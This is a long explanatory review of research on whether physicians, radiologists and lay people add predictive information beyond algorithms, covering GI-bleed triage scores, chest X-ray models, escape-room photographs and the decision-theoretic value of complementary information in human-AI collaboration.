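They also ran the test with two other definitions of the features. One matched patients only on their total score, and the other used the same nine characteristics but kept the four measurements as exact values instead of bands. The table shows how many informative pairs (those that differ in both decision and outcome) the physicians ordered correctly and incorrectly, with the p-value in brackets.

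| Number of pairs | Nine inputs, in bands | Total score only | Nine inputs, exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 right, 1 wrong (0.061) | 4 right, 0 wrong (0.043) | 5 right, 0 wrong (0.015) |
| 250 | 12 right, 1 wrong (0.003) | 11 right, 2 wrong (0.004) | 13 right, 2 wrong (0.005) |
| 500 | 21 right, 2 wrong (below 0.001) | 21 right, 3 wrong (below 0.001) | 23 right, 3 wrong (below 0.001) |
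| 1,000 | 42 right, 2 wrong (below 0.001) | 36 right, 3 wrong (below 0.001) | 36 right, 6 wrong (below 0.001) |
| 1,808 | 66 right, 4 wrong (below 0.001) | 71 right, 5 wrong (below 0.001) | 66 right, 6 wrong (below 0.001) |

The results with 100 pairs are inconclusive because at most six pairs are informative. The 0.043 for the total score comes from only four, too few for a strict sign test to reject. With more pairs the evidence becomes very strong. The 1,000 closest pairs all match exactly on the nine banded inputs, so poor matching cannot explain the result, and the probability of ordering at least 42 of 44 pairs correctly by chance is less than one in ten billion. Some pairs differ on the banded inputs only in the last row (265 of the 1,808).

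Matching on the exact values addresses the worry that physicians might only be using the laboratory results in more detail than the score does. No two patients match exactly on these values, so the false-positive guarantee no longer holds, but up to 1,000 pairs, the two patients in each pair are very close. Imperfect matching alone would give the physicians 36 or more of the 42 informative pairs at least 5% of the time only if the small differences left in the record favored the correct order in nearly three-quarters of such pairs. That seems unlikely for such close matches. It is more plausible with all 1,808 pairs, since the patients in some of those pairs are more than 30% of the maximum possible distance apart.

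The physicians were right in about 95% of the informative pairs, but only 44 of the 1,000 closest pairs were informative. In the other 956, the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome, so the 95% figure does not show how often physicians could tell similar patients apart. The covariance between decision and outcome is a better measure of how much the physicians add. It is about 0.056 among all patients, calculated from the physicians' sensitivity and specificity, and averages about 0.017 within the 1,808 pairs. The nine inputs therefore account for roughly 70% of the association between admission and adverse outcomes, and something else accounts for about 30%.

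Alur and colleagues conclude that no algorithm trained on these nine features can fully capture the information that physicians use. The data support this, but nine features are a small part of a health record. The test cannot show whether the physicians' additional information was unavailable to any algorithm, such as a pale face or a worrying conversation, or may have been in the record, such as the patient's age, a list of medicines, or whether the patient vomited blood. Vomiting blood was certainly in many of the records, because Alur and colleagues used it to find the patients, but it is not one of the score's inputs.

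### Which patients the physicians can tell apart

In 2024, Alur and colleagues tried to find out where the physicians' extra information lies. They set aside 724 randomly chosen patients for later checks and grouped the other 2,893 in three ways.

They first grouped patients whose nine inputs were all identical, which gave 669 groups. In each group they calculated the Matthews correlation between admission and adverse outcomes. If the physicians knew nothing beyond the nine inputs, and each test had a false-positive rate of 5%, about 33 of the 669 groups would still appear to show expertise by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.05/669, which keeps the chance of even one false positive among all the groups at 5% or less.

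Few groups could ever meet that standard. Suppose the physicians perfectly sort a group of four patients, the average size, by admitting the two who later do badly and sending the other two home. Choosing two patients to admit at random would do equally well one time in six. Even with perfect sorting, a group needs at least 17 patients before the probability of matching it by chance falls below the corrected threshold.

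Alur and colleagues estimated significance with the *bootstrap*, which recalculates the correlation on many random resamples of the same patients. This is unreliable in tiny groups. If four patients happen to be perfectly sorted, they stay that way in every resample, so the correlation looks more certain than it is. Alur and colleagues call the results from the 669 groups suggestive and rely on them only for the claim that physicians add information on average.

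Grouping patients by their total score avoids this problem, because there are no more than 24 groups and many of them are large. The physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes for most scores, after correction for the number of groups. This was true for patients with scores from 6 to 11, who are at high risk, and for patients just above and below the guideline cutoff. Extra information about patients near the cutoff is especially useful, because a small change in their estimated risk could change the decision. The result applies only to this score.

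The third grouping compares the physicians with a class of models. Alur and colleagues chose regression trees that apply at most three yes-or-no tests in a row, such as whether hemoglobin is below a certain level. The trees could use the total score as well as the nine inputs. They then ran the boosting algorithm of Globus-Harris and colleagues until no such tree could substantially improve the predictions within any group. This produced seven groups, ordered by predicted risk. The algorithm made changes only in groups with at least 50 patients, which reduced the risk of fitting noise.

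They tested the physicians on the 724 held-out patients. With seven groups, the corrected significance threshold is 0.05/7, or about 0.007, which is nearly a hundred times higher than with 669. The physicians' decisions were still meaningfully correlated with outcomes within the groups, most strongly in the fourth. The physicians admitted everyone in the highest-risk group, so their decisions could not distinguish between patients there.

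The seven groups show more precisely where the physicians help, but their result is less general than ExpertTest's, because a tree with more questions might separate patients in the same group. ExpertTest's result also applies to deeper trees, but only on average over all pairs. Together, the results make it unlikely that physicians were just applying a more complicated rule to the nine inputs. Neither result covers the rest of the health record.

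### Why squared error hardly fell

If the physicians add information, using their decisions should improve predictions. Alur and colleagues checked this by comparing two ways of predicting each patient's outcome. One used only the average outcome in the patient's group, and the other used a regression on the physician's decision, fitted separately in each of the seven groups. They estimated both on the 2,893 patients and tested them on the 724.

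| Prediction | Mean squared error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.1442 | 0.1278 to 0.1609 |
| Group average adjusted for the physician's decision | 0.1362 | 0.1211 to 0.1541 |

The error fell by 0.008, or about 5.5%. Alur and colleagues conclude that the physicians' judgment did not significantly improve predictions across the whole patient population.

This seems to conflict with the strong results above partly because the reduction in squared error depends on the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.24 removes less than 6% of the squared error. The physicians also admitted 86% of patients, so learning that they admitted someone changes the prediction only slightly. Learning that they sent a patient home changes it a good deal, but this happens for only one patient in seven. In the highest-risk group, the physicians' decision doesn't change the prediction.

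Comparing the intervals is also a weak test. Each interval mostly reflects which 724 patients happened to be in the test set. Both methods predicted outcomes for the same patients, so a difficult set would have raised both errors together. The intervals can therefore overlap even when there is a real difference between the methods.

For example, in a single hypothetical group of 724 patients with an average risk of 25%, physicians send home 20%, of whom 5% do badly, and admit the rest, of whom 30% do badly. Using these decisions to predict outcomes lowers the expected squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1775. Estimated separately, each error has a margin of about 0.015, so the intervals overlap heavily, much as the published ones do. If we instead calculate the improvement for each patient and then average, the margin is about 0.004, and the improvement of 0.010 is clearly significant.

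We can't tell whether the same is true of the real patients, because Alur and colleagues do not report the improvement for each one. The published intervals show that the improvement was small, but not that it was due to chance alone.

### Admit, discharge or defer

Hospitals care more about whom they admit than about squared error, so Alur and colleagues looked at policies that, for each of the seven groups, either admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the decision to the physician. They evaluated all 3⁷ = 2,187 such policies on the 724 patients and discarded any policy that another one matched or beat on sensitivity, the *false-positive rate* (the share of patients without an adverse outcome whom the policy admits) and the share of decisions automated. They highlight two of the remaining policies.

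| Policy | Decisions automated | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians decide for everyone | None | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Admit everyone in the group with the highest risk, defer to physicians elsewhere | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Defer to physicians only in the fourth group | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

The cautious policy automates decisions only for patients with a predicted risk of at least 90%. Physicians admitted all such patients in the test set, so the policy would have changed no decisions and has the same error rates as the physicians. Alur and colleagues see it as a safeguard that would get every high-risk patient immediate attention. It might help if physicians would otherwise miss one.

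About 300 of the 724 patients had an adverse outcome. The physicians sent home about one of these patients, and the more ambitious policy would have sent home about eight. But it would also have avoided nearly 100 unnecessary admissions, or about 14 for each additional patient wrongly sent home.

Alur and colleagues warn that this policy may be unsuitable for real patients. Under the US and international guidelines, an algorithmic rule should have a sensitivity of at least 99%, and a sensitivity of 97.4% means missing more than twice as many patients as that allows. The standard is hard to meet, since even the guidelines' own cutoff of 1 had a sensitivity of only 98% in the full sample under this definition of the outcome. It is also hard to verify with so few patients. A policy with a true sensitivity of exactly 99% would have about a 5% chance of missing nobody among 300 patients with adverse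 outcomes, so even missing nobody in this test set would barely be enough to show that a policy meets the standard.

The published rates are probably also a little too favorable, because Alur and colleagues chose these policies after seeing how all 2,187 performed on the same patients. Some policies will look good partly by luck. A hospital would need to test its chosen policy again on new patients.

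The physicians' contribution to the ambitious policy is also unclear. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 needs no physician, and in the full sample it had a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 57%. The ambitious policy's false-positive rate of 53.6% is only about three percentage points lower, a difference that could easily arise by chance among some 420 patients. Most of the reduction in unnecessary admissions seems to come from accepting more missed cases, which a hospital could do just by raising the cutoff. To show that the physicians' information improves decisions, we would have to compare policies that miss the same share of patients.

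### Models that read more of the record

Researchers have since built better models for these patients. In *Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based Machine Learning Model*, Shung, Chan and colleagues (2024) describe a model that uses data available in the health record within four hours of arrival. They trained and checked it on about 3,400 patients from two hospitals, then tested it on 926 from a third. The team includes several of the physicians who worked with Alur.

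The *area under the curve* is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a bad outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without one. It was 0.92 for the model and 0.89 for the Glasgow-Blatchford Score. The difference was larger at the threshold relevant to sending patients home. At 99% sensitivity, the model correctly identified 37.9% of patients as very low risk, compared with 18.5% for the Glasgow-Blatchford Score and 11.7% for the Oakland Score.

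So the record contains useful information that the nine inputs leave out, and some of what the physicians appeared to add in the earlier tests may be that same information. The 37.9% is not directly comparable with the physicians' specificity of 24%, because the two studies used different outcomes. Shung and colleagues counted transfusions but not readmissions.

*A Clustering-Based Machine Learning Approach for Mortality Prediction in Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (2026) describes a model that predicts death within 30 days from 16 clinical and laboratory variables. It was developed on 5,453 emergency patients and tested on 7,166 from another health system, where its area under the curve was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Glasgow-Blatchford Score. The comparison somewhat favors the new model because the score was designed mainly to predict who would need treatment.

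Both studies compare models with scores, but neither tests whether physicians' decisions still predict outcomes among patients the new model rates as similarly risky. A hospital would need to know this before relying on the model alone. A researcher could test it without much difficulty by grouping patients according to the model's predicted risk, as Alur and colleagues did with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, and checking whether physicians' decisions predict outcomes within each group.

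Older records would be best to use, because once physicians can see a model's score, their decisions will partly reflect it, and it becomes harder to tell what they would have known without it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Yale New Haven Health creates Epic application* reports that the health system has built a model of this kind into Epic, the most widely used health record system.

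## Chest X-rays and photographs

The triage physicians had met their patients, so they could easily have known things that were not in the record's nine entries. Alur and colleagues also studied a task in which humans and models both worked from the same chest X-ray. They then studied a task with photographs, in which people saw the picture and the models had only a list of measurements taken from it.

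### Eight models and three radiologists

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) released 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital for a public competition to detect five conditions, and kept another 500 cases hidden for testing. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) compared eight of the competing models with three radiologists on the test cases. For atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, the average Matthews correlation with the reference diagnosis was 0.59 for the models and 0.55 for the radiologists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.03 to 0.11, so neither group was clearly better.

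Alur and colleagues took the eight models as their model class and grouped the images by the models' yes-or-no answers. In one group of 148 images, 29.6% of the total, all eight answers were "positive". These answers can't separate images within the group, so the tolerance α is zero. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 images were positive and 42 were negative according to the reference diagnosis.

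| Who judges the 148 images | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% | 107 |
| Each of the eight models | 100% | 0% | 106 |

All three radiologists recognized some of the 42 negatives that every model got wrong. If we shuffle a radiologist's answers among the 148 images, the probability of an association at least as strong is below 0.1% for the first radiologist and about 2% and 3% for the other two.

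Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperform every model on this group, which is true of the Matthews correlation but hardly true of accuracy. They set the correlation at zero for a model that gives every image the same answer. The first radiologist answered "negative" for 35 images, 17 of which were positive, so letting her overrule the models would correct 18 false alarms but add 17 missed cases. Letting the second radiologist overrule them would correct 20 false alarms and add 29 missed cases.

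Her answers are more useful for adjusting a probability. The average risk of atelectasis in this group is 72%, but it is 79% when she answers "positive" and 49% when she answers "negative". Using these two figures instead of the average lowers the squared error by about 8%. A hospital could use her answers to decide which images need a second look, but not to overrule the models.

The grouping also ignores how confident the models were. Networks like these produce a probability for each image, and a cutoff turns it into a yes or no, so images with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 may both be "positive". Across the whole test set, the models' average area under the curve was 0.885, so their probabilities may well separate some of the 148 images too. In that case, the radiologists add information to the eight yes-or-no answers, but not necessarily to the probabilities behind them. Grouping the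 images by probability would settle this.

### The other four conditions

Alur and colleagues repeated the analysis for the other conditions in the competition. The correlations below are averages over all the test cases from Rajpurkar and colleagues. The counts come from *VisualCheXbert* by Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), who left out conditions with fewer than 50 positive cases.

| Condition | Positive cases out of 500 | Radiologists | Models | Result within groups |
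|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 104 | 0.67 | 0.62 | At least two radiologists beat the models on a sizable minority of patients |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | Under 50 | 0.36 | 0.34 | Same as for pleural effusion |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 151 | 0.57 | 0.64 | Similar pattern, too little power |
| Edema (fluid in the lung) | 78 | 0.51 | 0.55 | Similar pattern, too little power |

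The result for pleural effusion is the least surprising, because the radiologists already did better than the models on average, by 0.05 (interval 0.007 to 0.092). The models were clearly ahead for cardiomegaly.

The rarity of some conditions only partly explains the lack of power, since cardiomegaly was about as common as atelectasis, and consolidation was rarer than any of the others. The make-up of each group and the size of the radiologists' advantage also matter.

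### When radiologists also supply the diagnosis

Eight radiologists annotated the 500 test cases, all following the same procedure. The majority vote of five became the reference diagnosis, and the other three were compared with the algorithm. The outcome Y is therefore what most of those five radiologists saw in the image, which might differ from what a scan or an operation would show.

This matters because radiologists may share habits that have nothing to do with disease. Suppose half the images in a group contain a faint line, and each radiologist calls an image positive 80% of the time if the line is there and 20% if it isn't. Half the patients have a collapsed lung, whether or not the line is there. A majority of five radiologists will call 94% of the images with the line positive and 6% of the others. A sixth radiologist's answers will have a correlation of 0.53 with the majority's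 and zero with the disease. The test would correctly reject conditional independence, but only because her answers help predict how her colleagues read the X-rays.

The models were also at a disadvantage because they learned from a different kind of label, which Irvin and colleagues wrote software to extract from the summaries of radiologists' written reports. Jain and colleagues checked how well reports match images by having a radiologist label the reports for the 500 test cases. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. For atelectasis, kappa was at most 0.46, even when they resolved every uncertain report in favor of agreement.

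Some of the mismatch comes from the purpose of the reports. In 101 of the 500 cases, the panel saw an enlarged heart that was missing from the report's label. Jain and colleagues explain that radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart in intensive care reports unless something has changed. In 65 cases, the report indicated a pleural effusion that the panel did not see, partly because the reporting radiologist could compare the image with earlier ones and describe an effusion as "decreased".

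In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts checked 120 labels from the public dataset CheXpert. One disagreed with 61 of them and the other with 60, and the figures imply that both rejected 51 of the same labels. The sample was small and stratified, so these are not error rates for the whole dataset, but they suggest that radiologists often agree with each other that the labels used to train models are wrong.

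So a model could learn its training labels perfectly and still do worse than a radiologist only because the radiologist was answering the same question as the panel. Better training labels might remove the radiologist's advantage without any new information in the images.

Individual radiologists also disagree in ways that look random, which makes the test less likely to show that they add information. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), two radiologists gave the same answer for only 111 of 150 X-rays, a kappa of 0.46. Random errors in the reference diagnosis weaken its correlation with a skilled reader's answers, while habits the reader shares with the radiologists who made the diagnosis strengthen it. We can't tell from the 500 cases which effect is larger. To find out, researchers need an outcome that no radiologist decides, such as a blood test.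 The objection doesn't matter if a hospital only wants to predict what a panel of radiologists would conclude.

### Newer imaging models

The eight models date from 2021 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the group analysis with current models. Even these old models did better when Rajpurkar and colleagues ran them on 420 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Their average correlation was 0.04 higher than that of a different set of radiologists, and the radiologists no longer led on pleural effusion.

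Studies have compared newer models with radiologists mainly on accuracy. In *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave eight models and three radiology residents (doctors in training) multiple-choice questions about 200 cases. The best model, MedGemma, answered 83.8% correctly and the best resident 77.3%. The residents agreed strongly with one another and less consistently with the models. Residents and models might therefore complement each other, but reading habits shared among the residents could also produce this pattern. The correct answers came from radiologists' reports, so the reference problem remains.

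*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* examines how models represent images. A radiologist repeatedly chose which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third. Eighteen public models each agreed with the radiologist between 43% and 51% of the time, which is about chance, while a second radiologist agreed 73% of the time. Radiologists evidently organize these images differently from the models. But the radiologists were judging similarity, not making diagnoses, so the comparison doesn't show that the difference would help anyone predict disease.

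Suitable human data for a new test already exist. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses readings of 324 X-rays by 159 radiologists. They made 2,385 readings from the image alone and another 2,385 after seeing an AI's probability estimate. A researcher could group the images by a current model's probabilities and run the test on the unaided readings.

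The radiologists in the 2024 test also worked without the patient's history and earlier X-rays, which they usually have. The models did not see these either. Alur and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on what radiologists can add. However, much of that history is on file, and a model could use it too. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) reports that summaries from earlier hospital stays often contain enough information to predict the labels of later X-rays without the images.

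### Photographs of escape-room teams

In an escape room, a team has an hour to solve a series of puzzles and get out. For *Algorithmic and human prediction of success in human collaboration from visual features*, Saveski, Awad and colleagues (2021) collected 43,113 photographs that venues had taken of teams after the game. Winners held signs such as "nailed it!" and losers signs such as "so close...". Software read the signs to determine which teams had escaped, and a manual check of 500 photographs found one wrong label. About 42% of teams had escaped. Whether a team escaped is a matter of fact, so the study didn't need a panel of judges to decide the outcome.

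Saveski and colleagues recruited 400 people online, without selecting for expertise, and showed each person ten photographs with the signs blurred and the faces clear. Some first practiced on 4, 8 or 12 photographs and saw the answers. Accuracy was 58% without practice, 64% to 65% with 4 or 8 examples, and 67% with 12. The models used only features that software had extracted from the photographs, such as the number of people and their estimated ages, genders and smiles. The best of five standard models was right about 72% of the time.

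In 16% of photographs, the people with the most practice were right and the best model was wrong. Flipping a coin would have produced a similar figure, 14%, because the coin would be right about half the time when the model was wrong. Such disagreements alone are therefore weak evidence that people add information.

Alur and colleagues tested this directly on 860 of the photographs, which they divided into two groups based on the five models' answers. People added little in the larger group. In the smaller group, the 189 photographs where every model predicted an escape, they recognized some of the teams that had failed. This is the same pattern as with atelectasis.

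They then replaced the five models with a much larger class, all regression trees with at most five yes-or-no questions in a row. The boosting algorithm combined such trees into a predictor that was right on 72.2% of the test photographs, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. Its predictions divided the photographs into three sets of 259, 309 and 292. In each set, the judgments of all four groups of people, including those with no practice, still predicted who had escaped.

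### How less accurate people can still add information

A simplified example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a predictor sorts 200 teams into two groups of 100. In the first group 72 teams escaped, and in the second 28 did. Predicting "escaped" for the first group and "failed" for the second is right 72% of the time. Now suppose a person correctly identifies 67% of the teams that escaped and 67% of the teams that failed in each group. She is right only 67% of the time, because she doesn't know which group a team is in and can't use the difference in escape rates. But within each group she can tell which teams escaped better than chance, which the predictor can't do.

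In the first group, a team's chance of having escaped is 84% if she says it escaped and 56% if she says it failed. Using her answers this way lowers the squared error by almost 10%. It doesn't change the accuracy, because both chances are above one half, so the best guess for every team in the group is still "escaped".

The claim that no tree in the class could make the same distinctions is less well supported. The predictor gave every test photograph a probability of at most 10% or at least 90%. If those probabilities had been right, it would have been wrong in at most 10% of cases, but it was wrong in 28%. The algorithm had probably fitted noise in its training photographs, so new trees fitted within each of the three groups might find real differences that it missed.

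Even so, people had an obvious source of private information here, because they could see posture and facial expression, which the models received only as a few summary numbers, such as a smile score. The radiologists had no such advantage over the X-ray models, apart from any detail lost when the models processed the images. (Irvin and colleagues shrank each image to 320 by 320 pixels for their own network.) If the radiologists' advantage was real, it came mostly from reading the same image differently, which a better model could in principle learn to do.

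The photographs also show teams that already knew the result. People relied most on how much a team was smiling, so they were probably detecting partly the teams' reaction to winning or losing. Practice may also have taught them what a winner's sign looks like when blurred. Neither cue would help anyone forecast success before a game.

Saveski and colleagues chose not to use neural networks that take the photographs as input, because the features they learn are hard to interpret. If X were the photograph itself, posture and expression would no longer be private information, and people would be tested as the radiologists were, against an algorithm that also had the image.

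## How much the expert's information is worth

With enough cases, even a trivial amount of information produces a tiny p-value. Suppose a health system has records of a million patients whom its algorithm can't tell apart. Physicians admitted half of them, and 50.5% of those admitted did badly, compared with 49.5% of those sent home. The p-value is far below one in a billion. But using the physicians' decisions changes each patient's estimated risk by only half a percentage point and lowers squared error by one part in ten thousand. In the triage data, the p-values were also very small, but squared error fell by only about 5.5%.

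Squared error is a better guide to usefulness than a p-value, but it counts every improvement in a probability, even one that would not change a decision. A hospital needs to know how much the expert's information would improve its decisions.

### The gain to an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure this with decision theory. They assign a payoff to each combination of decision and outcome. They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often every combination of signals and outcomes occurs. She works out the probability of each outcome from the signals she has and chooses the decision with the highest expected payoff. R(V) is her average payoff when she has the signal V. The *complementary information value* of V is

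R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

where D stands for the decisions of the other party. To find out what physicians add to an algorithm, we let D be the algorithm's predictions and V the physicians' decisions. Switching the two gives what the algorithm adds to the physicians.

The value can't be negative, because the ideal decision-maker can always ignore V. It is zero if V is unrelated to the outcome once D is known. If the payoff is based on squared error, the value equals the reduction in squared error, as in the earlier regressions within indistinguishable groups. If D is one algorithm's predictions, a positive value has the same limited meaning as a positive result in a test against a single score.

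The ideal decision-maker's payoff is an upper limit on what any person, team or rule could achieve with the same signals, so the calculation is useful even if nobody behaves like her.

### Whether to take an umbrella

Guo and colleagues illustrate payoffs with the decision whether to take an umbrella. The payoff is −50 for taking one on a dry day, −100 for being caught in the rain without one, and 0 otherwise. If the chance of rain is p, the expected payoff is −50 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and −100 × p without it, so taking it is better when p is above one third.

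Suppose the forecast is a 60% chance of rain, and two experts can each improve on it. The first expert's information moves the chance to 50% or 70%, and the second's moves it to 20% or 100%. For each expert, the two possibilities are equally likely.

| Information | Chance of rain | Best decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 60% | Take it | 20 |
| Forecast and first expert | 50% or 70% | Take it either way | 25 or 15, average 20 |
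| Forecast and second expert | 20% or 100% | Leave it at 20%, take it at 100% | 20 or 0, average 10 |

The first expert's information is worth nothing here because it never changes the decision, while the second expert's is worth 10. With enough days of data, a test of conditional independence would detect both experts' information.

The first expert's information could still be valuable to someone with other payoffs. If carrying a needless umbrella cost 150, the cutoff would be 60%, and her information would be worth 12.5. The value of the information also depends on the payoffs for the radiologist whose answers moved the risk of a collapsed lung to 79% or 49%. A hospital that treats every patient with a risk above one third would treat all of them whatever she answered, so it would gain nothing from her answers.

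The value of a signal also depends on what else the decision-maker knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their mistakes are independent. If only one of them is available and flags a patient, the chance of disease is about 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83%. Either signal alone could therefore be worth nothing, because it would not change the treatment decision, even if the two together are worth a great deal.

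If the payoffs are unclear, an analyst can calculate the information's value at every possible cutoff. Any decision problem with a yes-or-no outcome is equivalent to a mixture of problems that each have a single cutoff, like the one third above, so a signal that is worth at least as much as another at every cutoff is worth at least as much for any decision. If the expert's information changes the probability at all, it has a positive value at some cutoff, though perhaps not at the one the hospital uses.

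### Estimating the value from past cases

The ideal decision-maker knows the true probabilities, but an analyst has to estimate them. The procedure of Guo and colleagues has four steps.

1. Collect past cases with the outcome, the other party's decision D and the signal V.
2. Train one model to predict the outcome from D and V together, and another to predict it from D alone.
3. For each case, find the decision with the highest expected payoff according to each model.
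4. Calculate the payoff that each of these decisions would actually have earned, subtract the second model's from the first's, and average over the cases.

The analyst has to use *cross-validation*, which means training the models on some cases and calculating payoffs on others. The first model has more inputs than the second, so it can fit more noise. If the analyst used the same cases for both, a flexible model could memorize the outcome that went with each value of V, and V would look valuable even if it were a random number.

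The models also have to be calibrated, because step 3 treats their outputs as true probabilities. If a model gives a 40% chance of rain on days when the real chance is 20%, people who rely on it will carry umbrellas needlessly, and V will look less valuable than it is. Guo and colleagues prove that the loss from such mistakes is at most twice the range of payoffs times the model's average calibration error. In the umbrella example, where the range is 100, an average error of 0.03 could make the estimate of V's value too low by up to 6.

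Calibration alone doesn't make the estimate good. A model that gives every case the average risk is calibrated, but using it would give every signal an estimated value of zero. The estimate also varies with the kind of model used. Guo and colleagues estimated the value of a set of chest X-rays with three kinds and got 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. The limits on the calibration loss were between 0.05 and 0.08, close to some of the estimates. The method is therefore safer for comparing signals than for measuring the exact value of any one.

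### Chest X-rays with a blood test as the outcome

Guo and colleagues predicted the results of two blood tests for heart problems, NT-proBNP and troponin, whereas the earlier X-ray study used other radiologists' diagnoses as the reference. They used X-rays and radiologists' written reports from a large teaching hospital in Boston. They trained five image models on 12,228 X-rays and tested them on another 12,229. The models' areas under the curve on the test set were mostly 0.76 to 0.78. Software reduced each report to a list of findings, each marked as positive, negative or uncertain.

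Every model added at least 20% of the total available value beyond what the reports provided. The total is what an ideal decision-maker could achieve with the reports and all five models. The reports also added value to every model. VisionTransformer was worth more than any of the other four models at every cutoff, so a hospital choosing among the five would not need to decide on its payoffs first.

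This is better evidence than the earlier study provided that radiologists' judgments contain information about the disease itself that the models miss. That information may come from the patient's history and earlier X-rays, so the result doesn't show that radiologists see more in the image. On the other hand, reducing their reports to a list of findings may have discarded some of what they knew.

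### Deepfakes and the people who saw the AI's answer

The second demonstration compares what people knew before and after they got help. Groh and colleagues had asked 5,524 people recruited online to watch videos and state how confident they were that each was a deepfake. The participants then saw the prediction of an AI that was right about 65% of the time, and could revise their answers. Guo and colleagues calculated how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from each set of answers, with a payoff based on squared error. They compared these gains with the gain from all the answers plus seven features of the videos, such as blurriness or a flickering face.

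| Signal | Share of the available value |
|---|---|
| AI predictions | About 65% |
| People's first answers | About 15% |
| People's answers after seeing the AI's prediction | About 30% |

(The shares overlap, so they do not show how much of the people's 15% the AI lacked.)

The assisted answers contained less than half as much information as the AI's predictions, which the participants had just seen. General overconfidence or underconfidence can't explain this, because the ideal decision-maker corrects for it before using the answers. Participants must have followed the AI in some cases and not in others, in a way that nobody could undo by looking at their final answers.

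One of the seven features was whether a face flickered. Knowing this would have improved people's answers more than it would have improved the AI's predictions, so the AI was probably already using this cue better than people were. Seeing the AI's predictions barely changed how much the seven features could have added to people's answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that people relied on the predictions without taking in the information behind them.

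### House prices, with and without a pointer

Guo and colleagues then tested whether an AI with more complementary information helps people more. They asked 421 people to guess the sale prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with help from an AI. Participants saw six features of each house, but two of them, the year of remodeling and the quality of the materials, had meaningless labels and altered values. One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. Guo and colleagues added noise to the first AI's inputs to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5% of the sale price. But the first could in theory reduce people's errors by 4.6 percentage points beyond the best use of their own guesses, and the second by only 2.0.

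Some participants saw only the AI's prediction. Others also saw a standard explanation (SHAP) of how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted price. A third group saw the same explanation with highlights on the features that gave the AI information people lacked. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of help reduced people's average error.

| AI | Prediction only | With explanation | With explanation and highlights |
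|---|---|---|---|
| More complementary information | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Less complementary information | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

Across all three conditions, the AI with more complementary information reduced errors by 6.24 points and the other AI reduced them by 5.96, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.555 after correction for multiple tests). The first AI did clearly better only with highlights, by 1.63 points (p < 0.001). Without them, the other AI helped slightly more.

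The highlights appear to have helped people use the information the first AI added, and they were significantly better than the plain explanation for that AI. But the 1.63-point gap also reflects a poorer result for the second AI, whose users did about a point worse with highlights than with the prediction alone. The p-values are probably too small as well, because they treat all 5,052 assisted guesses as independent although each person made 12. Guo and colleagues built the information gap into the experiment by disguising two features, so it shows only that highlights can help when the AI is known to have something to add.

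The same researchers reanalyzed 34,783 predictions that Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected from 1,088 people. The predictions covered four tasks, and people gave an answer both before and after getting an AI's advice.

| Task | Value the AI could add | Actual fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

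People's improvement was between 12% and 37% of what the AI could have added. Even these figures may overstate how much they learned from the AI, because some of the improvement may have come from correcting overconfidence in their first answers, which doesn't require any information from the AI. The percentage was highest on the task about cities, where people had the least to gain, so the value of the available information is only a rough guide to how much people will benefit.

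### Why available information goes unused

Amin and colleagues separate the two things that determine whether an AI helps someone. For squared error and similar losses, they prove that

actual gain = complementary value of the AI's information − cost of misusing it

The baseline for the gain is the best predictions the person could make alone. With squared error, the loss from misuse is the average squared difference between her prediction with the AI's help and the prediction an ideal decision-maker would make with the same information. If this loss is larger than the value of the information, her predictions with the AI are worse than the baseline.

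People can misuse a second opinion by forgetting that it rests partly on the same evidence as their own. For example, suppose an outcome has mean 0 and variance 1, and a person and an AI each observe it with noise of variance 1. On her own, the person can get her squared error down to 0.50. If the two noise terms have a correlation of 0.9, the AI's estimate adds little, and the best combination has an error of 0.487. But if she treats the AI's estimate as independent confirmation of hers, she will be too confident in what they have in common, and her error will rise to 0.533. In this example, treating the estimates as independent makes her less accurate than she would be alone whenever the correlation is above 0.75, even though the AI's information always has some value.

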